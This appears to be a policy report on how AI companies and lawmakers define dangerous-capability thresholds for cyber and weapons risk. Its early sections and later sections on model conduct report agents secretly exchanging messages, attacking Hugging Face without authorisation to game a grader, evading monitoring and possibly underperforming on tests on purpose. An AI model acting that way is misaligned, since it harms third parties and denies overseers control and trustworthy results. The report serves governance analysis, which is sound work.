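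Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide the work. Most agents already had the answer they needed but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so continuing to attack Hugging Face gained them nothing.

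Some agents noted in their reasoning that they might be acting without authorisation, but carried on. OpenAI calls the incident evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The people who chose the test and reduced the safeguards did not choose the victim or want the attack.

If "attempts" in the expected-harm formula means attacks by people who intend harm, the formula leaves out harm that agents cause without anyone intending it, because the number of attempts would be zero. A developer would need to calculate that harm separately, by multiplying the number of agent runs by the chance that a run goes out of bounds and the damage when it does. If agents run a million times and one run in 100,000 leads to a break-in, there will be ten break-ins without any malicious users.

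Resources still mattered. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning effort were the main drivers of the incident, and that they combined the computing power of separate tests by sharing their work. OpenAI had supplied that computing power, which an outside attacker would have had to pay for.

The operators' expertise did not prevent the attack. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the forbidden communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know its significance. The agents restored their message system on July 8, and OpenAI's monitoring did not issue an alert until July 19. CSIS criticises the company for fixing the immediate weaknesses and resuming training.

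The incident also exposes a gap in the release multipliers. Anterola and colleagues put the risk from internal use at close to zero, allowing only for dishonest staff, break-ins and theft of the model. Their paper is dated July 20, the day before OpenAI disclosed its role. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only, so restricting outside access could not have prevented what it did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

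This situation was unusual because the test rewarded hacking, safeguards were turned down and the agents had a great deal of computing power, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do the same. But a customer can also set an agent a task it can't complete and leave it running. Specialists with access to the agents' reasoning took 11 days to notice, so a novice who sees only the final answer might never find out.

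## How have companies and lawmakers written thresholds that do not depend on the user's skill?

Nobody asked for the attack on Hugging Face, so a threshold based on how much a model helps novices could not have covered it. Companies and lawmakers have written several thresholds that do not depend on the user's skill. A model crosses a substitution threshold when it can replace scarce human expertise, and an autonomy threshold when it can do the harmful task with little or no human help. Other thresholds depend on how much harm could result.

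*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month. The criminal gave the agent some preferences and a cover story. The agent then looked for ways in, collected passwords, took data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. Jackson and colleagues write that the attacker "watched" as this happened, but also that people stayed heavily involved in directing the work. A threshold that requires the model to act alone might cover the case under the first description but not the second.

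### Anthropic's specialist test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, set a threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make and deploy them. Since May 26, the threshold has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity now limits such projects. A model meets this threshold if a well-resourced team that would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist could use the model to get through the whole process, from design to release.

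Footnotes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July version, explain the main terms.

| Term | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Well-resourced team | For example, one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes |
| What the team would "otherwise" need | Judged against a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
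| Small number of specialists | For example, hundreds |
| Catastrophic harm | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |

The team's money and training are fixed, so the threshold depends only on whether the model can fill the specialist's place. Suppose such a team would complete a harmless stand-in project 5% of the time without a specialist and 40% of the time with one. A model that raised the rate to 15% would triple the team's chances, which most people would call significant help, but it would provide only 10 of the 35 percentage points that the specialist adds. A model that raised the rate to 38% would provide 33 of those points. Anthropic doesn't state what share would count as a substitute.

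Anthropic lists the May change as a revision that better tracks the danger it has in mind. In its report on Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company calls the change a clarification and says its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone.

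Anthropic is right about some of those arguments. A model that gives a team little help can't replace its specialist, so evidence of little help also applies to the new threshold. But the February wording concerned damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the current wording includes comparable damage. Showing that a model could help only with weapons on the scale of COVID-19 would have been enough to place it below the old threshold, but is not enough for the new one. Conversely, the model that raised the team's success rate to 15% might have crossed the old threshold but would probably not cross the new one. The change is therefore more than a clarification, although it may not have altered the result for any actual model.

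An agent that could take a novice through the whole process could also help a well-funded team with doctorates. The threshold should therefore trigger before novices can use such an agent to make new weapons. It doesn't cover known weapons, for which Anthropic still uses the threshold that refers to people with basic technical backgrounds. The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks by users, so an agent like the one in the 17-organisation case would not cross any of its thresholds. According to Jackson and colleagues, a separate Anthropic compliance document sets risk tiers for cyberattacks and includes the extent of automation as one consideration.

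The specialist test would be very hard for outsiders to check, because nobody can run the real project and a fair comparison would need volunteers from a group of perhaps a few hundred people. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes risk reports with some redactions and shows outside reviewers the unredacted text. Since July, the policy has made clear that different reviewers may read different sections, so perhaps no single outsider assesses the whole argument.

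The same policy has a more exact substitution threshold for automated research. One way for Anthropic's models to cross it is to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. An outsider with access to the company's records could at least check the cost. For weapons, Anthropic could similarly state what share of a specialist's contribution the model would have to supply on a set of stand-in projects.

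### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI's two thresholds for cyberattacks don't mention the user. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. The second comes close to describing a novice directing an agent, because a novice can always supply a goal.

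OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The framework's cyber tier equivalent to High does refer to the user, covering substantial uplift to "small organizations". The wording is otherwise almost the same as in the Preparedness Framework, and the tier equivalent to Critical still mentions no user.

OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of that material in training, the company built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built complete attacks on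 a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system.

This is strong evidence about those systems, but the definition requires "many" systems and OpenAI describes only a few. Readers can't tell how many others it tried, how often Astra failed, or what number would have been enough. OpenAI also ran at least some of the tests on a version with wider cyber access than ordinary users get. Testing that version is the right way to measure what the model can do, but it doesn't show what a novice could get from the public version. AISI's Zero Energy results offer some outside support for the finding.

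After several weeks of delays, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model to the public on September 3, two days after announcing its Critical rating. In October it released another Critical-rated model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that developers pay half as much for Terra as for its predecessor, and that OpenAI's example of a job for it is copying invoices into accounting software. A novice can now direct a Critical-rated model for the price of a subscription, so preventing misuse depends on the safeguards.

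OpenAI made these decisions under the April 2025 wording. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI plans the rewrite because models are approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version, so there is no new wording on novices to assess. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) instead describes new procedures, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use) and a review before a model moves from research to wider use. It also reports that OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

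### When the model's own conduct is the danger

For models as capable as Astra, OpenAI guards against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The Hugging Face incident would fall under the second danger. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the incident, to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra did not try in any.

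Astra was therefore more capable at hacking but behaved better in this test. A capability threshold would miss the difference in behavior because it covers only what a model can do, so a developer also needs to measure what the model tends to do.

A model that behaves well in a test may also behave worse outside it. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the first Astra model was already highly aware of being tested, and that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the first model could sometimes evade the company's monitoring when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Evading monitoring in a requested sabotage task is different from doing so unprompted, but it still makes monitoring a less reliable safeguard.

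Anthropic also has a threshold that does not depend on the user's skill. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. Whether a system meets the threshold depends on how much access people have given it and how well it can act alone and deceive. The threshold would not help with a novice's agent attacking 17 organisations, because the harm would be far below that level.

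OpenAI also studies a broader category, "long-range autonomy", that would suit the novice's case. It is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction, including any deception of people that the actions require. That would cover the phone calls and false identities that most hacking tests leave out. But it is only a research category, and OpenAI has not set a threshold for it.

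### Selecting users by identity and purpose

OpenAI released Astra widely but limited its strongest cyber functions to selected users, whom Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes as a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. In November it added a stricter level for GPT-6.2 Astra.

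| User | Treatment |
|---|---|
| General public | Refusals, filters and monitoring |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | The model refuses a wider range of cyber requests |
| Selected testers, then members of Daybreak Blue | Access for advanced defensive work |
| People separately approved for Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra on cybersecurity |

Access depends on approval rather than skill, so a beginner with an approved defensive job could get more from the model than an expert without approval. According to system card passages that thezvi quotes, approval applies only to a particular field and use, and approved users still face restrictions on the most dangerous help. This approach makes sense for agents because it controls access to the model that supplies the skill.

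It works less well against people who lie about who they are or what they want, or who take over an approved account. OpenAI also has a financial reason to approve customers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

A criminal without approval has to get past the public model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of harmful cyber requests designed to do this, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But someone who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further filters and can act against accounts, so the true risk could be much lower. Independent testers can try to break the refusals themselves, but they can't easily check whether OpenAI approved the right people.

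### Outcomes and prices

Some developers start from the harm. In its 2025 framework, Meta named an outcome, then a scenario that would lead to it, then the capability a model would need. One outcome was a fully automated break-in to a company network protected by good security practices. In the scenario, the attack had to cost significantly less than hiring criminals on the black market, take little time, or both.

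The black-market price of a break-in is a sensible baseline for an agent. People without skill could already hire a hacker, so an agent makes them more dangerous only if it is cheaper, faster or easier to obtain. If an illegal service charges $20,000 for a break-in, and an agent costs $200 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success with the agent costs $400 on average, or 2% of the service's price. Testers could make this comparison without deciding who counts as a novice, but black-market prices are hard to observe, and the service may include things the agent doesn't, such as hiding the payment.

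Meta's outcome would still miss much of what novices can do, because it covers only break-ins to well-defended networks. The FortiGate attacker did a great deal of damage by abandoning difficult targets for easy ones. Meta also listed a capability, solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as reliably as a professional, but this is a poor guide to attacks on defended networks.

Meta's later Advanced AI Scaling Framework still separates high-skill from low-skill actors in its scenarios. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends less on who the user is. In version 3.0 of its framework, which Jackson and colleagues quote, the threshold covers uplift sufficient to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This resembles the expected-harm formula, and it could include large numbers of small attacks by novices. If an agent led to 50,000 more successful attacks a year, each costing $20,000,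 the added harm would be $1 billion. But the wording doesn't define "sufficient" or "severe", so an outsider who accepted these numbers still could not tell whether the agent had crossed the threshold.

Magic's policy is more exact. One of its criteria is that the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, to a tenth or less. This criterion specifies a kind of user, but others could try to reproduce the number.

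### Definitions in law

Lawmakers in California and New York, and the experts who drafted the European Union's code of practice, defined catastrophic or systemic risk without referring to the attacker's skill.

| Text | Harm | Conduct or help that counts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or certain serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
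| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | The creation or use of such a weapon; conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it |
| The EU code of practice | No fixed number | Help with such weapons or with large cyberattacks; people losing control of a model; harmful manipulation |

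New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with legislators that brought it close to California's law.

California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the most direct in treating the model's own conduct as a danger. SB 53 lists the crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft. The European code covers the model's conduct under loss of control, while its cyber and weapons categories concern help to attackers. The code also refers to significantly lowering "barriers to entry" for malicious people, which is close to the idea of novice uplift but could equally cover a barrier of money or time.

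A novice who types one instruction and leaves the agent alone probably provides no meaningful oversight. If the agent then carried out a cyberattack that did enough damage, this clause of the Californian definition would cover it. The clause might not cover an equally damaging attack if the attacker corrected the agent every few minutes. It probably would not have covered the Mexican government intrusions, because the operators stepped in often. The clause works best for the least involved operators, for whom skill-based wordings make least sense, but it leaves a gap when an agent supplies the skill and a person still supervises.

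A threshold based on the size of harm excludes most of what novices have done so far. If all 17 organisations in the 2025 case had paid the highest ransom, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the amount in California's law. Restoring their systems might have cost much more, but is unlikely to have cost a hundred times as much. The law also counts each incident separately, so the 50,000 attacks in the earlier example would add $1 billion of damage in a year without any of them coming near the legal definition.

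These definitions also don't specify when a particular model needs stronger safeguards. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them set those thresholds themselves. Signatories of the European code must also define their own measurable risk tiers.

OpenAI's legal framework classes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it as loss of control. To reach the middle loss-of-control tier, a model must match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection. California's clause doesn't require a model to hide anything. An agent that openly carried out a novice's attack might therefore fall below OpenAI's middle tier, though the company's cyber tiers could still cover it. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

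The legal threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, is also far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. A model could therefore pose a systemic risk under the law without posing what OpenAI calls a risk of severe harm.

### A probability instead of a description

Jackson and colleagues consider the industry's cyber thresholds fragmented and incomplete. They argue that many rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting test results to real attacks. They also consider government thresholds vague. They want numerical thresholds that also quantify uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

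They propose calculating these numbers with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which each fact's probability depends on the facts leading to it. New evidence about one fact changes the probabilities of the others. The researchers apply the method to phishing, which they break into parts such as how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI can tailor them to a victim, how much of the attack it can automate, and how well defences work. They don't propose a single threshold for everyone to adopt.

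An invented example shows how such a network could replace a description of the user. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new agent can carry out a certain attack alone, and a novice has a 20% chance of getting past its safeguards. A novice who gets past them succeeds half the time if the agent has the ability and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The developer requires stronger safeguards once a novice's overall chance of success exceeds 5%.

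The developer then runs a test that a capable agent passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time. If the agent passes, the chance that it is capable rises to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66%.

| Situation | Chance that the agent is capable | Chance that a novice's attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 3.7% |
| The agent passes | 66% | 6.9% |
| The agent passes, and the developer halves the chance of getting past the safeguards | 66% | 3.5% |

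The test result puts the model over the threshold until better safeguards bring it back under. A developer could add the operator's skill to the network as another fact and see how much it changes the answer. The same method can then handle both tasks where skill makes almost no difference and tasks where it makes a large one, which a fixed category of novices can't.

The method also makes disagreements easier to locate. An outsider who doubts the 6.9% can object to a specific input, such as the 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, and recalculate. But if that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the result could be anywhere from 1.7% to 13.9%, which is a range that extends both below and above the threshold. Using a network doesn't make up for missing evidence, and an exact-looking result may make it harder to see how much of it is guesswork.

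A developer must also decide how far to trust the tests. In the biological assessments of GPT-6.2 Astra that thezvi summarises, OpenAI's own tests for the High level showed a slight decline, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's framework allows for this by using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. A developer using a Bayesian network could include the probability that a capable agent fails on purpose, which would make a poor test result weaker evidence of safety.

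### Since Anthropic's pause

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of the company's new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also delayed early training of its next model from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. These steps slow Anthropic's work but don't change how it defines a dangerous model, so the specialist test and the wording about basic technical backgrounds appear to remain in place.

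In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes principles for legislation. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the principles would let regulators block the training or release of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models, and some outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.

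Such a law would need thresholds that a regulator could apply without relying on the developer's judgement. An autonomy threshold would be the easiest to adapt to cover hacking. The regulator could keep unpublished test networks, give the agent one plain instruction and a fixed budget, and decide in advance what success rate would meet the threshold. Anthropic's specialist test would be much harder to enforce, because the regulator would first have to establish how well a few hundred rare experts perform.
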